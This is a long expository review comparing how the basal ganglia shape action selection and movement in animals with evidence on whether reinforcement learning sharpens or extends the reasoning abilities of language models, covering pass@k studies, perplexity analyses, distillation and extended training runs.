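To test the idea, Thura, Cos and colleagues (2014), in *Context-Dependent Urgency Influences Speed–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Decision-Making and Movement Execution*, trained two monkeys to watch 15 tokens jump, one every 200 milliseconds, from a central circle to one of two targets. The monkeys could reach at any time for the target they expected to end up with more tokens. After the reach, the remaining tokens jumped faster, every 150 milliseconds in "slow" blocks of trials and every 50 in "fast" blocks. A monkey that committed after five tokens therefore saved half a second in a slow block and a second and a half in a fast one. The monkeys settled for less evidence as a trial went on. In the fast blocks they decided more hastily and also moved their arms faster, as if one signal controlled both the decision and the movement.

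In a 2017 paper, David Thura and Paul Cisek compared cells in the cortex and the globus pallidus during the same task. In the cortical areas that prepare and execute reaches, activity followed the changing evidence from the tokens and reached about the same level about 280 milliseconds before the movement. The evidence had only a weak effect on cells in the outer segment of the globus pallidus, and almost none in the inner segment, which sends the output to the thalamus. Many cells in both segments tracked time instead. As the monkey deliberated, 19 cells in the outer segment became more active and 11 in the inner segment became less active. Activity levels also differed between the slow and fast blocks, as expected of an urgency signal.

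This is the most direct evidence that the cortex can settle a choice while the basal ganglia influence only its timing. The numbers of cells are small, however, and in the circuit that Carland and colleagues propose, the inner segment still has a part in the final commitment. Once the cortex leans strongly enough towards one target, inner-segment cells that prefer that direction join in, and positive feedback completes the decision. Thura and colleagues later compared three cortical regions and two nuclei of the basal ganglia in one task. According to Gail's *Turning decisions into actions* (2022), they concluded that the regions form a single integrated system. That makes it harder to defend a strict division between a cortex that chooses and basal ganglia that set the pace.

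### How a movement unfolds

Reward can also change how an animal carries out a chosen action. *Opponent and bidirectional control of movement velocity in the basal ganglia* reports an experiment in which a computer timed stimulation of either direct-pathway or indirect-pathway cells to the movements of mice. Over many trials the mice came to move faster or more slowly. The change outlasted the stimulation, and drugs that block dopamine abolished it. Neither the mice's choice of action nor their motivation changed. Stimulating either pathway could increase or decrease speed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one pathway starts movement and the other stops it.

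Learned skills depend on the striatum for more than speed. In one task, rats earn water by pressing a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart. Over a month of training, each rat develops its own intricate routine to fill the interval. According to *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, rats need the dorsolateral striatum to learn such a routine, but not the neighbouring dorsomedial part. The routine as a whole is new behaviour, although each rat assembles it from movements it can already make.

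Rats learned to perform a sequence of movements both by following cues that indicated the next movement and as an automatic routine. Lesions of part of the striatum impaired the fine details of the movements in both cases, but disrupted their order only in the automatic routine. This suggests that the striatum shapes movement in both cases and also supplies the order when nothing else does.

When researchers silenced the main motor output of the basal ganglia in two monkeys, the monkeys' reaches became slow and inaccurate, equally in long-practised sequences and random ones. The monkeys still performed the practised sequences fluently, anticipating each target, so the memory of the order must have been stored somewhere else. This differs from the rat result, but the two don't strictly contradict each other, because the animals learned different skills and the interventions were at opposite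 ends of the circuit.

Inferring control from activity is also risky. A Harvard study covered in Neuroscience News' *Basal Ganglia Switches Neural Codes for Learned vs. Innate Skills* found that activity in the basal ganglia of rats accurately reflected both learned and innate movements, but in two unrelated codes. The researchers concluded that the basal ganglia drive the learned movements and only track the innate ones.

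### Teaching the cortex

In 2010, Robert Turner and Michel Desmurget combined the evidence on speed and on learning by describing the basal ganglia as a "vigorous tutor". In this view, the basal ganglia set the vigour of movements and help other regions learn them, and those regions can eventually produce the movements without the basal ganglia.

The best-known evidence for teaching comes from a 2005 study in which Anitha Pasupathy and Earl Miller recorded from the striatum and prefrontal cortex of monkeys learning by trial and error which pictures meant "look left" and which meant "look right". Activity in the striatum changed quickly to reflect the correct response. Activity in the prefrontal cortex changed more slowly, along with the monkeys' performance. We would expect this order if the striatum taught the cortex, but the two could also have learned separately at different speeds.

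The order can be reversed within a single trial. In monkeys that had already learned what the cues meant, information about the chosen action appeared in the globus pallidus 30 milliseconds later than in the cortex, according to *Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association*. This is consistent with the basal ganglia learning first which action is rewarded, because the cortex can represent the action sooner on a given trial once it has learned it too.

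Topalidou and colleagues propose a mechanism for the teaching. In their model, both the cortex and the basal ganglia hold a competition between options, and the motor cortex expresses the result. The striatum learns from reward. The cortex uses Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, and in its simplest form is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,y$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $x$ and $y$ are the activities of the two cells. This is the three-factor rule without dopamine. The cortex doesn't register whether an action paid off, only that it happened. It can still acquire good habits, because the basal ganglia make the rewarded action happen more often. Suppose they steer the animal to the better option on nine trials out of ten. The cortex then gets nine times as much practice at that option as at the worse one, and in time it prefers it without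 help.

If the rewards change after long practice, the striatum can adjust while the cortex keeps making the old choice, so the model needs no separate switch between flexible choice and habit. It also explains the surgical puzzle, because the cortex can choose between options whose values have already been learned, but learning those values requires the whole loop.

Topalidou and colleagues tested a prediction of the model in monkeys that chose between two symbols, one of which brought water on 75 per cent of trials and the other on 25 per cent. Blocking the output of the basal ganglia before the monkeys learn which symbol is better should make their choices random. The striatum should still learn the difference, even though it cannot influence the choice, because random choices still reveal how often each symbol brings water and dopamine can still reach the striatum. Topalidou and colleagues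 report that the monkeys' behaviour confirmed this hidden learning. This shows that the striatum can learn from actions that other circuits select, as Lindsey and colleagues' efference copy would also allow.

Control can also pass from the cortex to the basal ganglia. After rats practise some skills heavily, their motor cortex disengages and control moves at least partly to the basal ganglia, as *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* explains. *Remembrance of things practiced* models this transfer with fast learning in the cortex and slow learning below it. The striatum therefore teaches the cortex only for some skills in some animals, and songbirds are the best example.

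### Where a songbird's variations come from

A young zebra finch memorises the song of an adult, usually his father, and practises until his own song resembles it. Two pathways in his brain meet at RA, a region that corresponds to the motor cortex and controls the muscles for singing. The motor pathway carries the learned song to RA from a region called HVC. The anterior forebrain pathway passes through Area X, which corresponds to the mammalian basal ganglia, then through the thalamus and a cortex-like region called LMAN. A bird needs the anterior forebrain pathway to learn his song but not to sing it afterwards, so researchers can switch off the learning circuit and study the song that remains, which is much harder to do in a mammal.

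*Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit* (Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee, 2005) reports that inactivating LMAN with drugs in young zebra finches quickly made their songs much less variable, in the sounds and in their order. The variability returned when the drug wore off. Cells that project from LMAN to RA also fired very differently from one performance to the next. The learning pathway therefore seems to produce much of the experimentation itself. This only partly conflicts with the idea that the cortex proposes and the basal ganglia only choose, because LMAN is a cortex-like part of the loop, and the experiment doesn't show that Area X generates the variations.

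Andalman and Fee (2009), in *A basal ganglia-forebrain circuit in the songbird biases motor output to avoid vocal errors*, tested whether the same pathway also pushes the song in a useful direction. According to MIT News, a computer monitored the birds' singing and played white noise over some versions of the song. The noise depended on pitch, and within hours the birds had shifted their pitch to avoid it. When the researchers inactivated the output of the learning pathway, the birds kept singing but the learned shift disappeared at once. The motor pathway was still producing the old song, and the learning pathway had been correcting it as the birds sang.

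The correction is also precise. *Dynamic top-down biasing implements rapid adaptive changes to individual movements* later reported that electrically stimulating LMAN in a brief window just before the syllable a bird had learned to alter eliminated the learned shift. The stimulation was too weak to change ordinary song much.

Andalman and Fee found that the correction moved from the learning pathway to the motor pathway within a day, after which it no longer depended on LMAN. This is the clearest form of the tutor account, in which the basal ganglia circuit first produces the better performance and the motor pathway then learns to produce it alone.

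The connections in RA change as a young bird learns to sing. Garst-Orozco, Babadi and Ölveczky (2014), in *A neural circuit mechanism for regulating vocal variability during song learning*, found that the inputs to RA that carry the learned song become fewer and stronger, while the inputs that bring variability stay much the same. The song becomes stable because the learned signal grows. Miller, Cheung and Brainard (2017), in *Vocal learning promotes patterned inhibitory connectivity*, found that RA in Bengalese finches has fewer inhibitory connections after learning, but that the proportion of pairs in which an inhibitory cell and an output cell connect in both directions more than doubles. These studies compare birds at different stages of development, so they can't separate the effects of practice from those of growing up. The white-noise experiment is stronger evidence that feedback changes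 the motor pathway, though it doesn't identify which connections change.

Charlesworth, Warren and Brainard (2012), in *Covert skill learning in a cortical-basal ganglia circuit*, tested whether the learning pathway has to produce the variations it learns from. They blocked its output to RA while they trained Bengalese finches to change their pitch. The birds didn't improve during training, but they switched almost immediately to the better pitch when the researchers lifted the block. Inactivating LMAN itself during training prevented the learning altogether. So the pathway had to be active for the birds to learn, but it could learn from small variations from elsewhere in the brain. To do this, it needs detailed information about what the motor regions are doing, such as an efference copy.

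### Whether small steps lead somewhere new

An adult bird's song varies slightly, and reward can act on that variation. In 2007, Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard played noise over some of the natural variations in the pitch of adult Bengalese finches' songs, and the birds shifted their pitch to avoid it. The birds might only have sung some of their old pitches more often, or they might have reached pitches they had never sung before, in which case reward would have extended their behaviour. A change in average pitch does not distinguish these possibilities unless it is large compared with the full range of pitches the bird sang before training.

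An invented example shows how small steps could move a bird's pitch beyond its original range. The bird sings one syllable at an average of 3,000 hertz, and the syllable's pitch follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 hertz. Each day, noise covers every performance below that day's average. By the next day, the bird's average has moved to the average of the performances without noise, about 24 hertz higher, and its pitch varies around the new average as widely as before.

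| Days of training | Average pitch | Chance that the untrained bird sang this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 Hz | 1 in 2 |
| 1 | 3,024 Hz | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 3,048 Hz | 1 in 18 |
| 4 | 3,096 Hz | about 1 in 1,500 |
| 6 | 3,144 Hz | about 1 in 1.3 million |

Half of the bird's performances escape the noise each day, so learning never has to wait for a rare event. After six days, the bird's average pitch is one it would almost never have sung before. This result assumes that new variation appears around each new average. If the bird could only draw on its original set of pitches, learning would stop at the top of that set. Andalman and Fee's finding gives some reason to expect new variation, because once the motor pathway has absorbed a shift, the variability from LMAN acts on the shifted song. Muscles and the vocal organ still limit the pitch, and a slightly higher note is much less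 novel than a new plan.

### The selection theorists' replies

Defenders of the selection hypothesis can accept most of these findings. Redgrave and colleagues expect the cortex to represent an action before the basal ganglia respond, so a delay of 30 milliseconds is consistent with their view. Defenders can also reply that a circuit that favours some pitches over others is still selecting, only among finer options and over a longer time. This is a fair reply to the songbird results, but if every bias towards a better outcome counts as selection, the hypothesis no longer predicts that the basal ganglia compare distinct actions and let one through.

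The token task is also an unusual place to look for a value-based selector. Neither target is better in general, and the right answer on each trial depends on the tokens, so preferences learned from past reward are of little use. Even so, the basal ganglia seem to affect more than the speed of decisions based on uncertain visual evidence. Branam, Gold and Ding (2024), in *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, recorded from the subthalamic nucleus of monkeys that judged noisy visual motion, and found several groups of cells with different patterns of activity. Stimulating the nucleus changed both the monkeys' choices and their response times. The effect on choices is hard to explain if the nucleus contributes only urgency.

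The direct and indirect pathways overlap strongly in monkeys, but this need not rule out selection either. Girard, Lienard and colleagues (2020), in *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia*, fitted a model with this overlap to anatomical data and recordings at rest, then found that it could select actions. Like the robot, the model shows only that such a circuit can select.

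Birdsong has choice points, where one syllable can lead to any of several others. Fujimoto and Hasegawa (2023), in *Reversible inhibition of the basal ganglia prolongs repetitive vocalization*, inhibited Area X in Bengalese finches and found only a weak effect on which syllable came next. This counts against the basal ganglia being a general selector, at least for well-learned songs. But the birds also repeated syllables for longer, which might well happen if an impaired selector failed to end one action and start another.

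O'Reilly and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the ventral and medial parts of the striatum behave more like a selector, with brief, distinct signals when an animal commits to a goal, while the dorsolateral part adjusts ongoing movement in a graded way. The lever-pressing routines and changes in speed mostly concern movement, whereas the ventral and medial parts connect with the frontal areas involved in goals and plans. We therefore can't infer how the basal ganglia treat thoughts from evidence that they shape movements gradually.

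## The case that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model

Nobody can record everything a bird might have sung before training, so it is hard to tell whether reward only makes some of its existing songs more common or leads to new ones. Language models are easier to test because researchers can keep a copy of the model from before training, draw thousands of answers from it, and check whether it ever solves the problems that the trained model solves.

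*DeepSeekMath* gave an early sign in 2024 that training might add little. The DeepSeek researchers tested a model with 7 billion weights (a "7B" model) on two sets of mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. Training made the model's most common answer across several attempts right more often, but did not improve pass@k. The researchers concluded that training had promoted correct answers that were already among the model's likelier ones, and had not improved its basic abilities. The training used a learned grader, so it was not strictly RLVR, and the starting model had already learned from example solutions. Yue and colleagues report that Xingyu Dang and colleagues saw something similar in 2025 with a much smaller model, whose pass@k on school word problems fell quickly during training and did not recover.

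### What pure sharpening would do

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, work out an idealised case. Suppose training could adjust the answers to one problem without affecting any other problem, and had to balance the average reward against a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best new probability for an answer $y$ is then

$$\pi(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}}{1 - c + c\,e^{\beta}}$$

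where $q(y)$ is the answer's probability under the base model, $R(y)$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $c$ is the base model's total chance of a correct answer. The weaker the penalty, the larger $\beta$ is. Suppose $c$ is 2 per cent and $e^{\beta}$ is 50. Every correct answer becomes about 25 times as likely, and the chance of success on one attempt rises to 51 per cent. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, and the correct answers keep their proportions relative to each other.

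In this ideal case, training can never lower pass@k. The trained model leads at small $k$ and the base model catches up as $k$ grows, so the two curves meet but do not cross. If the base model overtakes the trained one, training must have done something besides sharpening, such as lowering the chance of success on some problems, as in the invented test with problems A and B.

### Comparing models before and after training

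In April 2025, Yue and colleagues published a much broader comparison. For mathematics, they mostly tested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning and released, including versions of the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most of these models had been trained with GRPO and were rewarded only for correct final answers. The test problems ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, a hard American competition. For programming, Yue and colleagues compared two trained models with their base models. For visual reasoning, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on geometry problems with diagrams.

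For programming and visual reasoning, reinforcement learning started from models already trained to follow instructions or to imitate another model's reasoning traces. The experiments used these instead of true base models because reinforcement learning straight from a base model tends to be unstable and less effective on these tasks.

Yue and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem on the larger mathematics sets and 1,024 on the smallest ones. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples. Researchers usually give base models a few examples because without them the models often produce badly formatted or meaningless text. Omitting the examples kept the base model from learning anything about reasoning from them, but it probably also lowered that model's score on a single attempt, so part of the trained model's early lead may come from having learned to present an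 answer properly.

The trained models led at small $k$ in every domain, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. On AIME, two models known for their strong results there started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

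*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) describes a similar experiment with two smaller Qwen models and 256 answers per problem. Training clearly improved accuracy on a single attempt, but the curves converged as $k$ grew, without a clear crossing. This is close to what the ideal case predicts. Both convergence and crossing are evidence against training adding new abilities, but only crossing suggests that it also removes some.

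### Which problems each model can solve

Two models can have the same pass@k and solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, with 19 solved by both. Across both tests, training added one solved problem and lost eight.

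The distribution of success rates changed in a similar way. On Minerva, training the 7B model raised the number of problems it solved nearly every time and reduced the number it solved in 10 or 20 per cent of attempts. But it also raised the number it never solved. Average accuracy improved because the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

Wu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of this kind. They tested eight trained models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, against their starting points, and drew up to 8,192 answers per problem. One was ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that NVIDIA researchers had trained for an unusually long time to encourage exploration. Out of 3,404 problems, both versions of this model solved 2,388 and neither solved 793. After training, the model solved 48 problems it had not solved before, but failed 175 it had previously solved.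 All eight models lost more problems than they gained.

Some of these changes must be noise, because a model that rarely solves a problem can miss it even in thousands of attempts. Two identical models would therefore often differ on such problems, but gains and losses would be about equally common. A split of 175 to 48 is far too uneven to be noise alone. For one of the 14B models the split was 23 to 16, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. So there is good evidence that the small model lost coverage, but not that every model on the list did.

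Three kinds of puzzle show how differently training can affect coverage. Wu and colleagues compared an earlier version of ProRL with its starting model on each of them:

| Puzzle | Solved in one attempt: before → after training | Largest number of attempts | Solved within that number: before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% → 18% | 8,192 | 100% → 100% |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% → 88% | 4,096 | 90% → 100% |
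| Counting legs | 4% → 28% | 1,024 | 40% → 30% |

The dice puzzles are a clear case of sharpening. The starting model solved none of them in its first four attempts but all of them within 8,192, while the trained model solved all of them within 32. The trained model stayed ahead on the graph puzzles, though the starting model was still catching up, and the starting model overtook it on the leg-counting puzzles. ProRL was trained on this family of puzzles, so it usually wrote its answers in the expected form. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the prompts and accepted other notations, because otherwise some of the apparent gains would have come from better formatting.

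The number of attempts may also explain a result that seems to contradict this view. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed about 10 points ahead of its starting model on the programming test LiveCodeBench, from 8 attempts to 64. When Wu and colleagues tested the 7B version with 2,048 attempts, the starting model had caught up, scoring 62.8 per cent on one edition of the test against 62.5 for the trained model.

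A weakness of Wu and colleagues' evidence is that most of their starting models, including ProRL's, were already distilled, meaning they had learned from reasoning traces written by a stronger model. The comparison shows what reinforcement learning adds to a model that already reasons at length, which may differ from what it adds to a model trained only to predict text.

### Would the base model have written the same answers?

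A trained model could solve an old problem in a new way, and a list of solved problems would not show it. Yue and colleagues therefore tested how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. They used a standard measure called perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y) = P(y)^{-1/T}$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability that a model gives to the whole answer, and $T$ is the number of tokens in it.

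A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token in the answer a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means the typical token had a probability of one half. Lower perplexity means a more probable answer for its length.

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and had both a 7B base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning write 16 answers to each. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, in the same range as the more probable of the base model's own answers. They inferred that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

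The inference is broader than the test can support. It rests on 32 answers from the trained model to only two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, which can hide one unusual step. In an invented trace, the base model gives 500 routine tokens a probability of 0.9 each and one decisive token a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is 1.14, compared with 1.11 if the decisive token were as routine as the others, although the base model would write the first trace about 900,000 times less often. We would expect low perplexity if training only sharpened the model, but it doesn't rule out that training added a crucial step.

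Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, repeated the measurement on part of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and followed it through training. The trained model's answers became steadily more probable under the base model, while the base model's original answers, including correct ones, became less probable under the trained model. Training therefore moved the model towards answers the base model already favoured and away from the rest. This is better evidence of sharpening than results from two problems, although the objection about averages still applies.

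Wu and colleagues ran the test in reverse, using traces from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On problems the model could solve before training but not after, these traces became less probable. For such problems in AIME 2024, the perplexity of Claude's traces rose from 1.70 to 2.12. On problems the model could solve only after training, the traces became more probable, and perplexity fell from 1.65 to 1.38 on a set of olympiad problems. There were few newly solved problems, but the changes are what we would expect if perplexity reflects how close a model is to a solution.

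Sharpening need not make a model's wording more predictable. Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per problem from ProRL and its starting model and measured entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. Training made the final answers more consistent, cutting their entropy from 1.30 to 0.66, and raised average accuracy from 54.5 to 65.4 per cent. But the entropy of each next token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, so the model's wording became less predictable.

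### How much room is left for sharpening

If the base model can solve a problem within 256 attempts, an ideal sharpener would solve it on its first. Yue and colleagues call the shortfall from this ideal the sampling efficiency gap, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. To measure it, they trained the 7B base model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems with six algorithms, including GRPO and proximal policy optimization, and tested the trained models on 821 new problems of the same kind.

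The base model solved 10 per cent of the new problems in one attempt and 69 per cent in 256. The six trained models solved between 24 and 28 per cent in one attempt, which was still 41 to 45 points below the base model's rate with 256. The algorithms differed little, which suggests that the gap is not due to any one of them. On the easier MATH500, the trained models solved about three quarters of the problems in one attempt, and the gap was only 21 to 23 points.

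The gap would be wider with 1,024 attempts instead of 256, because the base model's score would be higher. The measure also counts problems the base model solved by a lucky guess as ones that a better algorithm should solve every time. And it assumes that the base model sets an upper limit, which is the point in dispute. Still, a large gap means that reinforcement learning could improve scores for some time without adding any new ability. It also raises the possibility of improving scores without training, for instance by power sampling, which draws whole answers from the base model with probability proportional to their original probability raised to a power above 1.

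In this experiment, training had not yet reduced coverage by much. All six trained models slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH500, and three of the six did so on the new olympiad problems. This doesn't fit the claim that base models always come out ahead. The loss became clearer when Yue and colleagues continued training with GRPO:

| Training steps | Pass@1, practised problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, practised problems | Pass@256, new problems |
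|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 training steps. Over the next 300 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points. The extra training was therefore not worthwhile here, although a larger or more varied set of training problems might have changed that.

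Nguyen and colleagues found a similar decline in models trained on about 40,000 problems. Averaged over four tests, pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. They argue that training favours problems the base model already solves often, because a model learns only from answers it samples and rarely samples a correct answer to a hard problem.

### Tracing the options back to pretraining

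None of these experiments can show where a model's options came from, because companies such as Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, don't publish all their pretraining data. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models, with 150 million or 1 billion weights. The pretraining text included three sets of solved problems, each in a recognisable format: short Python programs, code in a different style, and solutions in plain language. The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning on school word problems and counted how often each format appeared in the answers.

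In a 150-million-weight model pretrained on all three sets, almost every answer became a short Python program within the first pass through the training problems. Accuracy rose fastest during this shift. The share of problems solved within 64 attempts fell slightly towards the end of training. The three formats acted much like competing proposals, because pretraining had supplied them all and reward made one dominant.

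Reinforcement learning usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. In one model, 62 per cent of the initial answers were in the second code style and 28 per cent were short Python programs, and the model settled on Python. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the second code style in pretraining. The new model started with a similar mix of answers, and its Python programs were still more accurate, but it settled on the second style and ended up less accurate than the first model. The billion-weight models tended to settle on plain language, even when it was the rarest format at the start.

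Nguyen and colleagues saw the same narrowing in a Qwen model that sometimes reasoned in code and sometimes in words. Words worked better on the training problems, so training gradually replaced code with words. But code had worked better on Minerva, and the model's performance there fell. Training can therefore suppress a strategy that the model already had and that works better on other problems.

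Zhao and colleagues also found gains that are harder to attribute to a change of format. After reinforcement learning on school word problems alone, one of their billion-weight models improved from 33.4 to 43.6 per cent on the harder MATH500. Models whose pretraining included similar problems improved most, which fits sharpening. On AIME problems, the models barely improved when given one attempt but solved more when given 64. Sharpening could explain this too, by making very rare successes somewhat less rare, but so could a real improvement in skill.

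### What distillation adds

Yue and colleagues used distillation to test whether the limit came from the model's size or design, in which case no training could remove it. They compared a 7B base model for mathematics with two models built from it, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other on reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every $k$. A model of this size could therefore learn to solve more problems, but it had not done so through reinforcement learning.

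A plausible reason is that a model trained on reward learns only from its own answers. In distillation, a teacher model provides the solution, and training makes the student more likely to produce it, however unlikely it was before.

Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison, with the same base model and the same set of problems. They trained one copy to imitate example solutions and another by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Coverage at 256 attempts held steady or grew on all six tests after imitation. After reinforcement learning, it shrank on four. On Minerva, the results were:

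| Model | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate solutions | 36.0% | 66.9% |
| Trained on reward | 40.8% | 55.2% |

The base model solved 63.2 per cent of problems within 256 attempts. The model trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the model trained by imitation solved more problems over many attempts.

If a model gains new abilities through distillation, the question is still how its teacher acquired them. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. Its traces may contain patterns that reward helped to create, or patterns that its base model, which is much larger than the students, could already produce. Comparing the students can't show which.

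### Current methods, not reinforcement learning in general

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods. They point out that reinforcement learning has discovered new strategies in Go and Atari games, where programs often start without pretraining. A language model has far more possible outputs at each attempt, so without pretraining it would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining guides the model towards sensible text, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to what it already tends to write, since most text far from that is nonsense and earns nothing.

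They suggest that better exploration, or training in which a model acts over several turns and learns from the responses, could weaken this limit. They also leave open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. The models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about the largest commercial systems.

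A method proposed by Nguyen and colleagues is a reason to take the limited claim seriously. It trains a model only on problems where its most probable answer is wrong, and penalizes it for forgetting the base model's answers. They compared it with GRPO on three models and four tests, using the largest number of attempts they ran for each. GRPO beat the base model in 2 of the 12 comparisons, while the new method did so in 9. Some margins were small, but models that lost coverage under ordinary training often kept or extended it under the new method.

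## The case that reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Much of the evidence for sharpening comes from short training runs. The model that Yue and colleagues followed most closely trained for 450 steps on 2,000 problems of one kind. If it solved few problems that its base model couldn't, the cause might be a limit set by pretraining, or just too little training on too few kinds of problem.

### Longer and broader training

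NVIDIA's ProRL project tested the second possibility. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the project's researchers reported that long training extended a small model's abilities on puzzles the starting model did badly on, such as those with shapes made of letters. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same project, describes how the researchers kept a model with 1.5 billion weights improving for so long.

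Long runs often stall because the model settles early on a narrow range of answers, which leaves GRPO little to compare. Liu and colleagues sampled rollouts at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, and skipped problems that the model always or never solved. In each update, they gave credit for raising a token's probability by up to 40 per cent, but for lowering it by at most 20 per cent. They also kept the penalty that pulls the model towards a reference copy, but periodically replaced that copy with a more recent version of the model.

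The training data held 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs. Liu and colleagues describe the method as stable over hundreds of thousands of steps, but don't give the exact number of steps for this model. When they extended the first run, scores on programming-contest problems fell sharply, and updating the reference copy restored them. A model's scores can therefore level off or fall because of a fault in the training procedure, even if the base model could still improve.

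Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 25.1 in science. The largest gain was 54.8 points on logic puzzles, but it is hard to interpret. The puzzle score averages graded marks, some with partial credit, so it is not the share of puzzles solved. The starting model also tended to put its answers in a box instead of between the tags that the puzzles asked for, so it scored badly even on simple algebra. Some of the gain must come from learning where to write the answer, which Liu and colleagues call relatively easy. On harder categories, such as games, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. Liu and colleagues suggest it lacked basic skills or knowledge and might need more supervised examples before reward could help.

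The starting model was also a distilled model, not a base model. Liu and colleagues report no pass@k curves, and the later ProRL model that Wu and colleagues tested had lost coverage overall. The project shows that longer training can keep raising single-attempt accuracy, but that alone doesn't show that coverage grew.

### How many successes a model needs

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a better-controlled experiment, how too little training can look like a limit of the base model. The researchers pretrained very small models on text puzzles they had written themselves, so they knew exactly what the pretraining text contained. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers varied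 how often the pretraining text showed a player switching to the hammer at that point, then trained the models with GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward.

When the pretraining text showed the switch in 1 of every 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs learned it. Reward made the switch rarer, because the key usually worked and most rewards came from using it. But when training on the 1-in-232 case lasted four or eight times as long, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

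The outcome depended on how many groups of rollouts would contain at least one success from the new action, a number they could estimate before training. One run in ten learned the switch with about 10 such groups, half did with about 35, and nine in ten did with about 80. Suppose a model uses a rare method successfully once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 8 rollouts would contain a success about 0.8 per cent of the time, so the model would need roughly 4,400 groups to get 35 with a success. If the method works once in 100,000 attempts, it would need about 440,000. The threshold of 35 comes from these small models and shifts with the training settings, so it's only a rough guide for larger ones.

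This is sharpening, since the pretrained models already switched occasionally. But in the successful runs, the models also learned a more general rule, to try the other tool after the usual one fails, and nearly always applied it to all nine kinds of obstacle. In one run, the model never tried the other tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its tendency to switch on that kind rose by 93 percentage points. Reward for a rare success in one situation can therefore change a model's behavior in situations where it never had that success.

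### Making new skills out of old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has, and that the combination is a new skill. They wrote 25 functions that each change a string of letters in a fixed way, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if one function reverses a string and another doubles its last letter, applying them in that order to "abc" gives "cba" and then "cbaa".

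They first taught the functions one at a time to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The model wrote solutions while it could see a function's definition, and the researchers then trained it on the correct solutions with the definition removed, so that it had to remember what each function did. Training a model only on its own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning. They then trained copies of this model in different ways and tested them on function combinations left out of this second stage of training.

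| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Rewarding the model for solving pairs therefore helped it with longer chains it had never practised, raising accuracy on four functions from about 1 to 15 per cent. The skill carried over only partly, because if errors on each function were independent, 64 per cent accuracy on pairs would mean about 80 per cent per function, and so about 51 per cent on three functions and 41 per cent on four.

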